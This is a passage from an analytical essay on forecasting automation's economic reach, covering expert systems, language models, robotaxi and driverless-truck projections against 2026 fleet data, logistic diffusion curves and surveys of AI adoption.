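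Senator (2026) compares the expert-systems boom with today's in *Implications for AI Research* and notes that Oracle and other database suppliers built rule processing into their products. The vendor Inference ended up selling software for call centres. Phillips's title comes from a remark she heard in the industry, that people stopped calling a program AI once it worked. Some vendors encouraged this because years of overselling had given the label a bad name.

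Companies also built their own expert systems, and in 1993 this in-house development was worth more than vendors' sales. According to the Commerce Department, Reuters saved over $1.25 million in one year with a program that sorted its news stories into almost 700 categories. The US Army and Air Force used one to cut the time needed to plan an aircraft's cargo from about a week to an hour.

However, the absorption of expert systems into other software does not make the forecasts accurate, because INPUT was predicting what customers would pay for AI, and they paid much less. The Commerce Department also tried to count ready-made systems and parts embedded in other products, and put the two together at only $30 million. That is probably too low, because embedded features have no separate price, but it does not suggest a large hidden market by 1993. The absorbed systems matter more for a forecast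 of labour, because a rule inside a payroll program saves a clerk's time whatever the program is called. None of these sources gives a total for the hours saved.

### What language models change

Language models remove much of the work of writing rules. Nobody has to interview a doctor to give a model the textbook knowledge that MYCIN held, because the model learns it from text. Senator notes that nobody has curated this knowledge, so some of it may be wrong. Staff still have to explain what nobody has written down, such as which customers get an exception or why one machine keeps failing. They can now do so in plain English, so the employer no longer depends on a thousand scarce specialists.

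Customers also no longer pay $110,000 per seat. Language models need special chips, but suppliers buy them and charge customers a subscription or a usage fee. Senator points out that these chips come from some of the richest companies in the world and work with other computing equipment, whereas Lisp machines sold in small numbers, mainly to research laboratories.

Upkeep has become cheaper because the supplier trains new models, which keeps their general knowledge fairly current. The customer must still update its own instructions and documents, and should test its system again whenever the supplier replaces the model.

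Checking may even be harder with language models than it was with expert systems. When an expert system gave a wrong answer, an engineer could find the faulty rule and correct it. Early designers learned that users distrusted systems that couldn't show their reasoning, so they made the programs list the rules they had used. A language model stores what it has learned in a vast number of numerical weights, which, as Senator says, people can hardly examine. It also fluently answers questions far outside what it knows well, where an expert system would more often have found no rule to apply. The model can therefore do many more tasks, but its mistakes may be harder to spot.

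The software still has to be connected to the rest of the business. Senator's example is an airline reservation, which several agents may handle over several days. That work centres on a shared database, and a program that can't read and change the database is of little use however well it reasons. The airline also has to decide what the program may change.

Senator also gives a reason why even accurate expert systems did little for productivity. Diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so a program that diagnosed as well as a doctor saved little of the doctor's time. A compatible share estimated from the job's most impressive task would have been far too high. Language models are less limited in this respect, because they can also write up the notes, draft the referral letter and answer routine messages.

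Sales show this difference much better than the share of companies using AI. The Commerce Department estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of the Fortune 500 were using AI to some degree in 1993, and Senator cites a more recent survey in which 78 per cent of organisations used it in at least one part of their business. The surveys covered different kinds of organisation, but both count a company as a user if it has one working program. Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, however, was about 80 times what all North American AI vendors sold in the whole of 1993, and inflation explains only a small part of the gap.

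## Autonomous vehicles: trillion-dollar projections and the fleets on the road

Self-driving vehicles are a more recent precedent than factory robots or expert systems. In 2017 analysts projected that driverless cars would soon carry most American passengers and eventually earn trillions of dollars a year. By October 2026 Waymo, the largest American operator and a sister company of Google, had about 4,000 cars. It planned to have five times as many by the end of 2027, so the 2017 projections, which look foolish now, may look better in a few years.

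### Projections from 2017 onwards

Some forecasters multiply the miles people travel by a price per mile, as Uber did to reach its $6 trillion estimate. Others multiply the number of vehicles by what each could earn, or the number of drivers by their pay.

The boldest forecast came from the think tank RethinkX, which expected on-demand, self-driving electric vehicles to provide 95 per cent of US passenger miles by 2030, within ten years of regulatory approval. Automotive Fleet's *Self-Driving EVs Will Dominate Roads by 2030* reported the forecast in May 2017. According to Gardner Web, RethinkX expected these services to supply 6 trillion passenger miles at a quarter of the cost of using one's own car. It also expected the number of vehicles on American roads to fall from 247 million to 44 million.

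A month later, Lanctot (2017), in *Accelerating the Future*, forecast that driverless services would earn $7 trillion worldwide in 2050. The chip maker Intel commissioned the work from the research firm Strategy Analytics to "validate the hypothesis" of a huge new market. Consumers would pay $3.7 trillion and businesses, including freight companies, about $3 trillion. Lanctot assumed that people and firms would shift their spending on car ownership, taxis, car hire and public transport to driverless services, and that nearly half of all vehicles sold in 2050 would be fully autonomous.

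Little of that money is drivers' pay. If the 3.7 million American driving jobs paid $50,000 each, they would cost $185 billion a year, less than a tenth of the $2 trillion that Lanctot assigned to the Americas. People do most driving for themselves, unpaid, so a count of driving jobs would understate the market if driverless cars ever replaced private ones.

Lanctot estimated total revenue of up to $800 billion for 2030 to 2035. Intel's press release described a market growing "from US$800 billion in 2035", which presents the six-year total as a single year's revenue. Spread evenly, the total comes to about $133 billion a year.

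IDTechEx's *The Global Robotaxi Market Value in 2024 Will be $174B* has the wrong year in its headline, which makes the forecast look like a failure. The text gives 2045. The $174 billion covers sales of robotaxis (taxis that drive themselves), not fares, and assumes that sales grow 37 per cent a year for 20 years from about $320 million. At 27 per cent a year, they would reach only $38 billion.

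In 2025 the bank Goldman Sachs made a much smaller forecast for a much nearer date. It expected 35,000 American robotaxis in 2030, earning $7 billion, or $200,000 each.

| Forecast | Target year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| RethinkX, 2017 | 2030 | 95% of US passenger miles |
| Lanctot, 2017 | 2050 | $7 trillion a year in services worldwide |
| IDTechEx, 2024 | 2045 | $174 billion a year in vehicle sales worldwide |
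| Goldman Sachs, 2025 | 2030 | 35,000 US robotaxis earning $7 billion a year |

None of these target years has passed, so the large projections cannot yet be checked against outcomes as the robot forecasts for 1990 can. Some smaller predictions can be. IDTechEx expected that by the end of 2024 more regions would have approved cars that let the driver look away from the road, and it admits that progress was much slower. RethinkX's forecast has four years left, but it can be compared with the number of cars on the road.

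### Fleets in late 2026

DiMauro (2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*) reported in October that Waymo had 4,000 vehicles and would use part of a $5 billion loan to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo was serving 15 large cities in eight states and selling more than half a million rides a week (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

The cars are concentrated in a few cities. Bloomberg's breakdown from September, cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026), lists more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Several of the newest cities had only dozens.

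California's figures are the most detailed because its regulator publishes ride data. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, 50 per cent more than a year earlier.

Waymo's cars add about 50 million autonomous miles a quarter, or 200 million a year, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Even if every mile carried a passenger, that would be one in 30,000 of the miles RethinkX expected by 2030. To close the gap in four years, annual mileage would have to grow thirteenfold every year.

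The Chinese search company Baidu runs Waymo's closest rival, Apollo Go. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports from the company's results that Apollo Go's cars covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter of 2026. Baidu said the service had reached 30 cities by October, apparently counting places such as London where it was still testing. Tesla began driverless rides only in 2025 and, Stumpf reports, is nowhere near Waymo's scale.

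Driverless trucks are several years behind robotaxis. Aurora, a leading American developer, expected to have ten at the end of 2025 (Transport Topics, *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*, 2025). By June 2026 its trucks had driven 440,000 miles without a driver (Paxton, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, 2026), less than Waymo's fleet covers in a day. In its second-quarter results, Aurora (2026) said it was in a position to put hundreds of driverless trucks on the road that year.

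Aurora's second-quarter revenue was $2 million and its loss was $270 million, according to 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial report. The report says Aurora plans to have 200 trucks by the end of December. It describes the company's best-known order, 500 trucks for the carrier Hirschbach in 2027 and 2028, as a memorandum of understanding, which is usually weaker than a purchase contract.

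### Driving with nobody ready to take over

Cars that drive themselves well most of the time are already on sale. The 2017 projections depended on cars that can drive without anyone ready to take the wheel, which is much harder.

The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), written with the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), explains the levels engineers use to classify driving automation. In a Level 2 car, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver can look away but must take over within about ten seconds when the car alerts them. A Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, needs no driver within a defined area and set of conditions, and can bring itself to a safe stop. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere. Lanctot's $7 trillion projection depends on Level 5 cars, but the Forum's forecast of new car sales up to 2035 includes none.

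Waymo's reliance on remote staff shows how large the step to Level 4 is. Hubbard reports that they helped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles. An owner who had to take the wheel that often would consider the car almost fully automatic. But Waymo's fleet drives about 550,000 miles a day, and would need help about 2,700 times a day at the California rate. When a car with no driver needs help, it can't finish the trip until somebody responds.

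A rater who asks only whether a machine can drive would mark driving as compatible with automation at Level 2, long before an employer could remove the driver.

The average safety record is good. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California that quarter, counting even the slightest contact. That is 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable figures. Goldman Sachs cites Waymo's own studies, which found that its vehicles had far fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers.

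Regulators and the public also react to single events. BCG warns that one major incident can delay expansion for years. The World Economic Forum expects 4 per cent of new cars in 2035 to have Level 4 abilities, but estimates that strict rules after serious accidents could cut that to 0.5 per cent.

Every car in a fleet also runs on much the same software, so a company may have to withdraw all of them from a type of road at once, whereas one taxi driver can give up freeway work while the others continue. Waymo stopped driving on freeways for more than two months in 2026 and returned at the end of July. Its weekly rides in California were about 9 per cent lower in July and August than in June, and Hubbard thinks the pause explains at least part of the drop.

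### Approval and set-up, one city at a time

RethinkX counted its ten years from "regulatory approval", as if one authority would grant it on a single day. For the ten years to end by 2030, they had to start by 2020, when the public could ride in a robotaxi in only one city, Phoenix. In August 2026 California's regulator was still extending Waymo's permission, this time to 18 counties, including San Diego and Sacramento. RethinkX's *Transport-as-a-Service* gives the forecast as ten years from approval without naming a year, which makes that version very hard to prove wrong.

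Trucks cross more borders and face more sets of rules. In August 2026, Aurora and its rival Kodiak received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Days earlier, the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, had sued to have the rules repealed. Older laws also assume that somebody is in the cab. The World Economic Forum gives the example of the duty to place a warning triangle behind a broken-down truck.

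Once an operator has permission to run in a city, it still has to set up the service there. BCG estimates that starting commercial service in a new American city takes up to two years and $15 million to $30 million. Most of the money goes on software, connectivity and digital maps. The operator must also find sites for parking and charging, hire people to clean and repair the cars, and test the fleet on local streets.

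Growth within a city is slow too. According to BCG, operators add only 250 to 300 cars a year and need at least three years to cover a third of the area they want to serve. In a typical sprawling American city, that target area is only about a fifth of the city, so the service would cover about 7 per cent of it after three years. BCG's estimates for further growth are incompatible. It gives four to six years to cover the entire target area, but six to ten years to cover 80 per cent of it.

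Waymo is already beating some of these rates. In late October it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). But to meet its 2027 target, it would have to grow much faster, adding 16,000 cars in 14 months. At 300 cars a year per city, that would take 46 cities, about three times as many as Waymo serves now.

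### The price of a ride

Robotaxis currently cost more to run than taxis with drivers. BCG estimates the cost at $5 to $10 per kilometre and says most operators charge less than their costs to attract customers. It expects American fares to fall to about 80 cents per kilometre ($1.29 a mile) by 2035 as fleets grow and hardware gets cheaper.

How far the price falls determines which market the operators can enter. Goldman Sachs estimates that Americans pay more than $2 a mile for ride-hailing and at most a little over $1 a mile to own and run a car. At $1.29 a mile, a robotaxi would be cheaper than Uber but not cheaper than the customer's own car, so its market would be rides that people already pay drivers for. Goldman Sachs expects robotaxis to earn $7 billion in 2030, about 8 per cent of American ride-hailing revenue, which implies a total of about $88 billion.

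RethinkX's forecast requires a price of roughly 25 cents a mile, a quarter of the cost of owning a car. Goldman Sachs expects robotaxi depreciation to fall from 35 cents a mile in 2025 to 15 cents in 2040, and insurance from 50 cents to 23. Those two costs alone would total 38 cents a mile in 2040, a decade after RethinkX expected private cars to have nearly disappeared from American travel. Goldman Sachs doubts that robotaxis will end car ownership, and thinks many people will eventually prefer to buy a self-driving car.

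Counts of replaceable drivers also leave out the cost of remote staff. According to Goldman Sachs, one person currently looks after about three cars, and the bank expects this to rise to ten by 2030 and 35 by 2040. At the 2030 ratio, a fleet of 35,000 would need 3,500 people on duty whenever all the cars were running.

Empty miles raise the cost of every paid ride. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger, up from 41.1 per cent in the second. The average ride was 4.25 miles, but the cars drove more than eight miles for each one. If running a car cost $1 a mile, each mile with a passenger would have cost $1.70 in the second quarter and $1.92 in the third. Empty miles also add to the work of remote staff, because requests for help rise with miles driven, not with rides.

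Hubbard suggests the increase may have occurred because Waymo added cars faster than it gained customers, sent cars to learn new areas, or spread them less efficiently while freeway service was returning. Some of these causes are temporary, but a taxi that collects people on demand will always drive some distance without a passenger.

Empty driving also undermines RethinkX's forecast of 44 million vehicles. To supply 6 trillion passenger miles, each vehicle would have to provide about 136,000 a year. A Waymo car drives about 50,000 miles a year, of which about 26,000 carry a passenger if the California share holds elsewhere. Even with two passengers on every trip, it would provide less than two-fifths of the passenger miles the forecast requires.

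BCG estimates that an operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 vehicles, probably in 10 to 15 cities, to cover its operating costs. That gives Waymo a reason to expand while it is losing money on rides. Its 2027 target would put its fleet at the top of BCG's range.

The calculation for trucks is simpler because the customer is a business comparing costs. Goldman Sachs estimated that a driverless truck cost $6.15 a mile to run in 2025, compared with $2.61 for a truck with a driver. At those costs, almost no trucking could be automated profitably, however much of the driving a machine could do. The bank expects the driverless cost to fall to $1.89 by 2030, while rising wages push the cost of a truck with a driver up to $2.80. If that happens, driverless trucks would be cheaper on suitable routes within a few years.

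### Lower forecasts, some of them already too low

By 2025 many forecasters had lowered their projections. The World Economic Forum said predictions about driverless vehicles had tended to be "overly optimistic". It expected large robotaxi fleets in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, up from six in 2024, and expected most new cars to need an attentive driver long after 2035.

In 2026, BCG forecast 700,000 to 3 million robotaxis worldwide by 2035. Its central case is 1.32 million, with about 850,000 in China, 350,000 in the United States and 120,000 in Europe. BCG expects robotaxis to take 55 to 85 per cent of taxi and ride-hailing trips in wealthy cities once the fleets are fully grown. It expects private cars to remain the main choice for journeys with several purposes, such as a school run on the way to work.

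These forecasters started from how fast an operator can enter a city and add cars, much as the Hunts started from robot purchases in 1983. They treated existing travel as a limit on how many cars a city could use, then asked how long the operators would need to reach that limit.

The new projections can be repeated without their qualifications as easily as the old ones. The World Economic Forum's summary says that driverless trucks could account for up to 30 per cent of new truck sales in the United States by 2035. But its detailed forecast gives nearly 30 per cent only for medium-distance routes between depots, and lower shares for other kinds of trucking.

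The lower forecasts may also prove too low. If Waymo has 20,000 cars at the end of 2027, it alone will have 57 per cent of the cars Goldman Sachs forecasts for all American operators in 2030. BCG's limit of 300 cars a year per city would also look out of date.

Goldman Sachs looks much less cautious about trucks. It expects 25,000 driverless trucks in 2030, hauling freight worth about $18 billion a year. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Aurora's manufacturing partner aims to reach a production rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026. Four years at that rate would add only 4,000 trucks, so the forecast requires much faster production or several other successful companies.

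Goldman Sachs's revenue figures also look high. They work out to $720,000 a year per truck, whereas Aurora plans to have 200 trucks earning revenue at a rate of $80 million a year, or $400,000 each.

### Right about the size, wrong about the date?

Supporters of the 2017 projections can argue that the projections were wrong only about timing. The robotaxi fleet is growing much faster than the stock of robots or sales of expert systems did in the 1980s. Goldman Sachs counted just over 1,500 robotaxis in the United States in 2025, and Waymo alone had 4,000 by October 2026. Waymo has borrowed money for more, and Hyundai says it will build tens of thousands of cars for the company.

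Lanctot's forecast requires less extreme growth than its size suggests. If each robotaxi earned $200,000 a year, revenue of $7 trillion would take 35 million of them. A fleet of 4,000 would reach that number by 2050 if it grew by about 46 per cent a year, well below Waymo's current rate. Lanctot's estimate for 2030 to 2035 also fits current expectations. BCG's central case of 1.32 million vehicles would earn about $264 billion in 2035 at the same revenue per vehicle, twice the average that Lanctot projected for the period. The comparison is rough, because lower Chinese fares would reduce the total for BCG's fleet and Lanctot's figure includes freight.

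The weak point is the assumption that growth and revenue per vehicle will both hold up. Few technologies grow at a constant rate for 24 years, and operators would have to cut fares to attract car owners, so each vehicle would earn less per mile. In California, more cars have not always brought more riders. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Waymo's miles rose by 18 per cent while its rides fell by 3 per cent. September's weekly record was only 8 per cent above the previous peak, in April.

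The size of the American fleet in 2030 will help settle the argument. If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars at the end of 2027 and the national total then doubles each year, there will be 160,000 by the end of 2030. The table compares that total with Goldman Sachs's forecast and with BCG's American figure for 2035, in case the country reaches that figure five years early. The calculations are based on each car earning $200,000 a year, giving 125 rides a week as Waymo's do now, and driving 26,000 miles a year with one passenger.

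| US robotaxis at the end of 2030 | Yearly revenue | Rides a week | Share of RethinkX's 6 trillion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | $7 billion | 4.4 million | 0.015% |
| 160,000 | $32 billion | 20 million | 0.07% |
| 350,000 | $70 billion | 44 million | 0.15% |

A fleet of about 35,000 would mean growth had slowed sharply after 2027, and would be evidence that the projections were wrong about more than timing. At 160,000, robotaxis would have more than a third of the American ride-hailing market implied by Goldman Sachs's figures, and BCG's forecast for 2035 would be too low. Rides would have to rise with the fleet, because 160,000 mostly empty cars would show only that companies could borrow easily.

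Even the largest fleet in the table would carry a tiny share of American travel, so no likely fleet size in 2030 could confirm RethinkX's estimate of the market. Fares would be better evidence. If operators were charging less than $1 a mile by then and still covering their costs, car owners would have a financial reason to switch, and a market of trillions of dollars would be much more plausible. If fares had settled between $1 and $2 a mile, the taxi and ride-hailing trade would be a better guide to the market's size.

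The first test comes much sooner, at the end of December 2026, when Waymo reportedly wants to have 8,000 cars. It would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks.

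## How long a profitable technology takes to spread

Driverless cars may one day earn the trillions that analysts projected in 2017 and still arrive decades later than expected. A count of jobs doesn't show such a delay because it contains no date. The diffusion share (d) is the fraction of profitable work that firms have handed to machines by a given date, so multiplying N × w × s × f by d gives the pay for the work that machines have taken over by then.

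In the invented occupation, machines could do $27 billion of work a year more cheaply than people. If firms have automated a tenth of that work, d is 0.1 and machines are doing $2.7 billion of it a year.

### The logistic curve

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, faster in the middle, and slowly again at the end, when only reluctant or badly placed users remain. Forecasters often represent this pattern with a logistic curve:

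d(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here t is the number of years since the technology went on sale, t0 is the year in which firms have handed over half of the profitable work, and k sets the speed. In the early years the share handed over multiplies by exp(k) each year, so with k at 0.5 it grows by about 65 per cent a year. At that speed it takes just under nine years to climb from 10 to 90 per cent.

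Suppose two forecasters agree that k is 0.5 but disagree by five years about the halfway point.

| Year | d if halfway in year 8 | d if halfway in year 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 50% | 7.6% |
| 13 | 92% | 50% |
| 18 | 99% | 92% |

For the invented occupation, the year-8 forecast is $13.5 billion with the earlier t0 and about $2 billion with the later one. Moving t0 five years later cuts the year-8 forecast by 85 per cent but the year-18 forecast by only about 7 per cent. The choice of t0 therefore matters a great deal to an investor who has to sell the shares in year 8, even if both forecasters are right about the eventual size of the market.

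Early data seldom show how fast a technology will spread. Suppose a survey in year 3 finds that firms have handed AI 3 per cent of the work it could profitably do. Logistic curves with growth rates (k) of 0.5 and 0.3 can both fit this result. In year 2 the two curves would have stood at 1.8 and 2.2 per cent, a gap that few surveys could detect, but by year 8 they reach 27 and 12 per cent.

The speed also depends on wages. Tani (1987), in *Future Penetration of Advanced Industrial Robots in the Japanese Manufacturing Industry*, fitted logistic curves to the number of robots in Japan, which matched past data very closely. But Tani thought that extending such a curve gave decision-makers little insight, and so built a second model in which factories buy more robots as wages rise relative to robot prices. This model predicted about 120,000 advanced robots in Japanese factories in 1995 if wages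 stayed flat, and more than a million if wages grew by 4 per cent a year.

### Machine tools on paper tape

Numerically controlled machine tools are lathes, drills and milling machines that follow coded instructions, at first on paper tape or cards. The American aircraft industry developed them with government research money to make parts more precisely, and other firms could buy them from the mid-1950s. Enthusiasts expected them to spread wherever people cut metal, and by the early 1960s observers thought they seriously threatened the growth of machine operators' jobs.

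Hunt and Hunt found that American factories had 8,100 numerically controlled machine tools in 1965 and 73,000 in 1981. Yet after 25 years they made up only 3 to 4 per cent of the country's metal-cutting tools. Annual shipments had fallen in seven of the previous 16 years.

Hunt and Hunt give three reasons why programmable machine tools spread slowly. People had overestimated how widely the tools would be useful, since the tools beat ordinary machines only on jobs that needed great precision or came in medium-sized batches. Few firms knew much about them, and using them meant changing how the factory worked and finding people who could write the programs. The hardware alone cost $150,000 to $200,000 in the early 1980s, more than many small workshops could afford.

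Only part of this is slow diffusion. Where the tools had no advantage, or cost more than they saved, firms were right not to buy them, and the job-count arithmetic should record that in s or f. Ignorance and the shortage of programmers belong in d, because they held back firms that would have gained. A 1978 survey suggests that ignorance was common. Among firms with 50 to 100 employees that were likely candidates for the tools but did not use them, more than 72 per cent had never evaluated them, so they had not rejected them as too expensive.

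The 3 to 4 per cent is therefore a share of all metal-cutting tools, whereas d is a share of only those that were candidates for replacement. If every metal-cutting tool was a candidate, d was about 3.5 per cent. With the stock growing by 12 per cent a year, as it did in the 1970s, the logistic curve then puts the halfway point about 28 years away. If only one tool in five was a candidate, d was already 17.5 per cent and the halfway point was about 11 years away. An observer in 1981 could have supported either forecast with the same sales figures.

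### Factories that kept their shafts

Programming skills and a changed factory layout are examples of complementary investment, spending on the data, equipment, training and reorganisation that a technology needs before it becomes profitable. The best-known study of such investment is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), in which the economic historian Paul David asked why electricity took so long to raise productivity in American factories.

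Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not pass half until about 1920. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the power from the shafts to each machine. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but did not change how the work was done.

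The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. A factory no longer needed several storeys packed around the shafts, so owners could build on one floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But owners had to abandon buildings that still made money and find architects and engineers who understood the new layout. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s, and David credited electric motors with about half of the acceleration.

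Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) explained in *The Productivity J-Curve* why official statistics can miss this kind of investment. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year. The firm moves ten of them to cleaning up its records, redesigning procedures and training colleagues. Output falls to $9 million and measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, because the statistics count the ten workers' hours but not the new procedures they produced. Three years later, the new procedures let the same 100 people produce $12 million. Measured productivity is now 20 per cent higher than at the start, but the statistics still leave out the earlier work that made this possible. Plotted over time, measured productivity falls and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

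Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson counted the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software, and estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure. The early part of the curve matters most for forecasting labour. In the example, nobody loses a job during the dip, and a firm may even hire people to do the reorganising.

The J-curve can explain a delay but can't predict how long it will last or whether the gains will arrive. A technology that will eventually produce gains can look the same for years as one that never will. Buyers of expert systems also spent heavily on staff and maintenance before seeing any gains, and many never saw them.

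### Why AI might follow the same path

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating four things that people often treat as one: better AI methods, products built on those methods, people starting to use the products, and organisations changing to take advantage of them. Methods can improve in months. Products take longer, because a system that usually works is not reliable enough for a hospital or bank. Organisations change more slowly still, since they have to rewrite procedures, retrain staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Regulators add further steps where an error could kill somebody. The main historical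 example is the electrification of factories, as described by Paul David.

They also dispute the evidence that AI is already spreading unusually fast. A widely reported survey found that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most of them used it only occasionally, so it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

The essay dates from April 2025, and AI agents can now finish some tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This doesn't refute its argument, which allows for rapid progress in what models can do. The argument depends on whether organisations can change only as fast as people can reorganise them. If AI can do much of the reorganising, the comparison with electricity is much weaker, because people had to redesign factories themselves to make use of electric motors.

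### What usage records measure

Murugan and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor's essay alongside work by Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), Anthropic researchers who tried to measure the gap between what models can do and what people use them for. Massenkoff and McCrory call their score "observed exposure".

They began with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of whether a language model could at least double the speed of each task. They then counted a task as covered if it appeared in enough work-related conversations with Claude. Tasks that people had fully automated got full credit, and tasks where Claude only helped got half. They averaged the scores for each occupation, weighting each task by the time it takes.

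Language models could in theory speed up 94 per cent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered 33 per cent. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75 per cent, while 30 per cent of workers had no coverage. Authorising drug refills for pharmacies was one of the uncovered tasks, although raters had judged that a model could easily speed it up. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that legal limits, software requirements and the need for human checks hold back the use of AI for such tasks.

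Workers in the occupations with the most coverage had not become unemployed at a noticeably higher rate since late 2022. The method would have detected a difference of about one percentage point. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in these occupations had fallen by 14 per cent, a result that was only just statistically significant.

Dividing 33 by 94 gives 35 per cent, but this is an unreliable estimate of the diffusion share. Claude's records leave out what people do with other companies' models, which makes the figure too low. They also treat a task as covered once enough people use Claude for it, even if most workers in the occupation still do it by hand, which makes the figure too high. The 94 per cent also includes tasks that would cost more to do with AI than without it.

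Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, tested a further problem with the records. They built ten versions of an exposure score from the same kind of data, using several releases from Anthropic, some covering its consumer service and some its service for businesses, and data from Microsoft's Copilot. They then used each version to estimate how employment had changed in more exposed occupations after ChatGPT appeared, keeping everything else the same, including the 13.1 million survey records of American workers from 2015 to 2024.

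All ten versions linked greater exposure to lower employment, but the largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. A one standard deviation increase in exposure went with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using Anthropic's earliest consumer data, and 0.22 points using the latest. When Yin and Ogut compared Anthropic's two services directly, the consumer data implied that AI had reduced employment, while the business data implied an increase too small to distinguish from zero.

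The versions differ mainly because the services have different customers. Computer and mathematical workers are 3.4 per cent of American employees, but computer and mathematical tasks account for 32 per cent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 per cent of business use. When Yin and Ogut adjusted the scores to match the actual workforce, the estimated effect on employment shrank by 42 per cent with Copilot's data and by 93 per cent with the main Anthropic score.

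Sorting conversations into tasks introduces errors too. Bick and colleagues found that classifications of chat records tend to put too many conversations into generic activities. More than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written material, though occupations that include this task employ only 1.6 per cent of workers. The most common 5 per cent of tasks made up 19 per cent of AI use in a survey of workers but 57 per cent in the chat records. A forecaster who estimated d from one company's records would partly be measuring who that company's customers are and how its software labels their requests.

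### Surveys of firms and workers

Surveys avoid the problem of unrepresentative customers by asking firms and workers directly. The main American one is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which divides 1.2 million businesses into six groups and questions one group every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer set of AI questions that the bureau added between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly one in ten of those asked, so the results could be biased if firms interested in AI were more or less likely to reply.

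*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 per cent of firms surveyed in September 2023 said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and that the figure was about 10 per cent by late 2025. The US Census Bureau then changed the question to ask about AI use in any business function, which immediately raised the figure to more than 17 per cent. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces the bureau's figures, shows a rise from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026.

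The bureau changed the wording again from 19 October, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because of an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, so the new term does not seem to have confused many people.

Other surveys give much higher numbers:

- Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41 per cent of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025.
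- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, questioned nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 per cent of their firms used AI.
- St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses paying for an AI product in September 2026 at more than half. The data appear to come from Ramp, a company that handles business payments, whose customers may be keener on new software than most firms.

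| Survey | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census, early October 2026 | US firms using AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Census, average to early October 2026 | The same, with 250 or more employees | 40.7% |
| Allen, November 2025 | US workers using generative AI for work | 41% |
| St. Louis Fed, September 2026 | Businesses paying for AI | Over 50% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Firms in four countries using AI | 69% |

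Much of the gap between surveys of workers and surveys of firms comes from what they count. Most American firms are tiny, so a count of firms gives a five-person café the same weight as a bank. When Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by number of employees, the share using AI rose from 18 to 32 per cent. Workers can also use chatbots without their employer knowing, which a survey of workers would count but a survey of firms would not.

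The Census series is long enough to compare with a logistic curve. From November 2025 to October 2026, the share of firms using AI grew at a rate corresponding to a k of about 0.5. If that rate holds and all firms eventually use AI, half of them will be using it around the end of 2028. The older, narrower question gives nearly the same k but puts the halfway point, t0, in about 2030, so changing a few words in the question moves t0 by a year or more.

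Firms have also become better at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed describes research by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' expectations with their reported use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14 per cent. At the end of 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were. These forecasts cover only six months, much less than an investor or a training college needs.

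### The case that AI will spread faster

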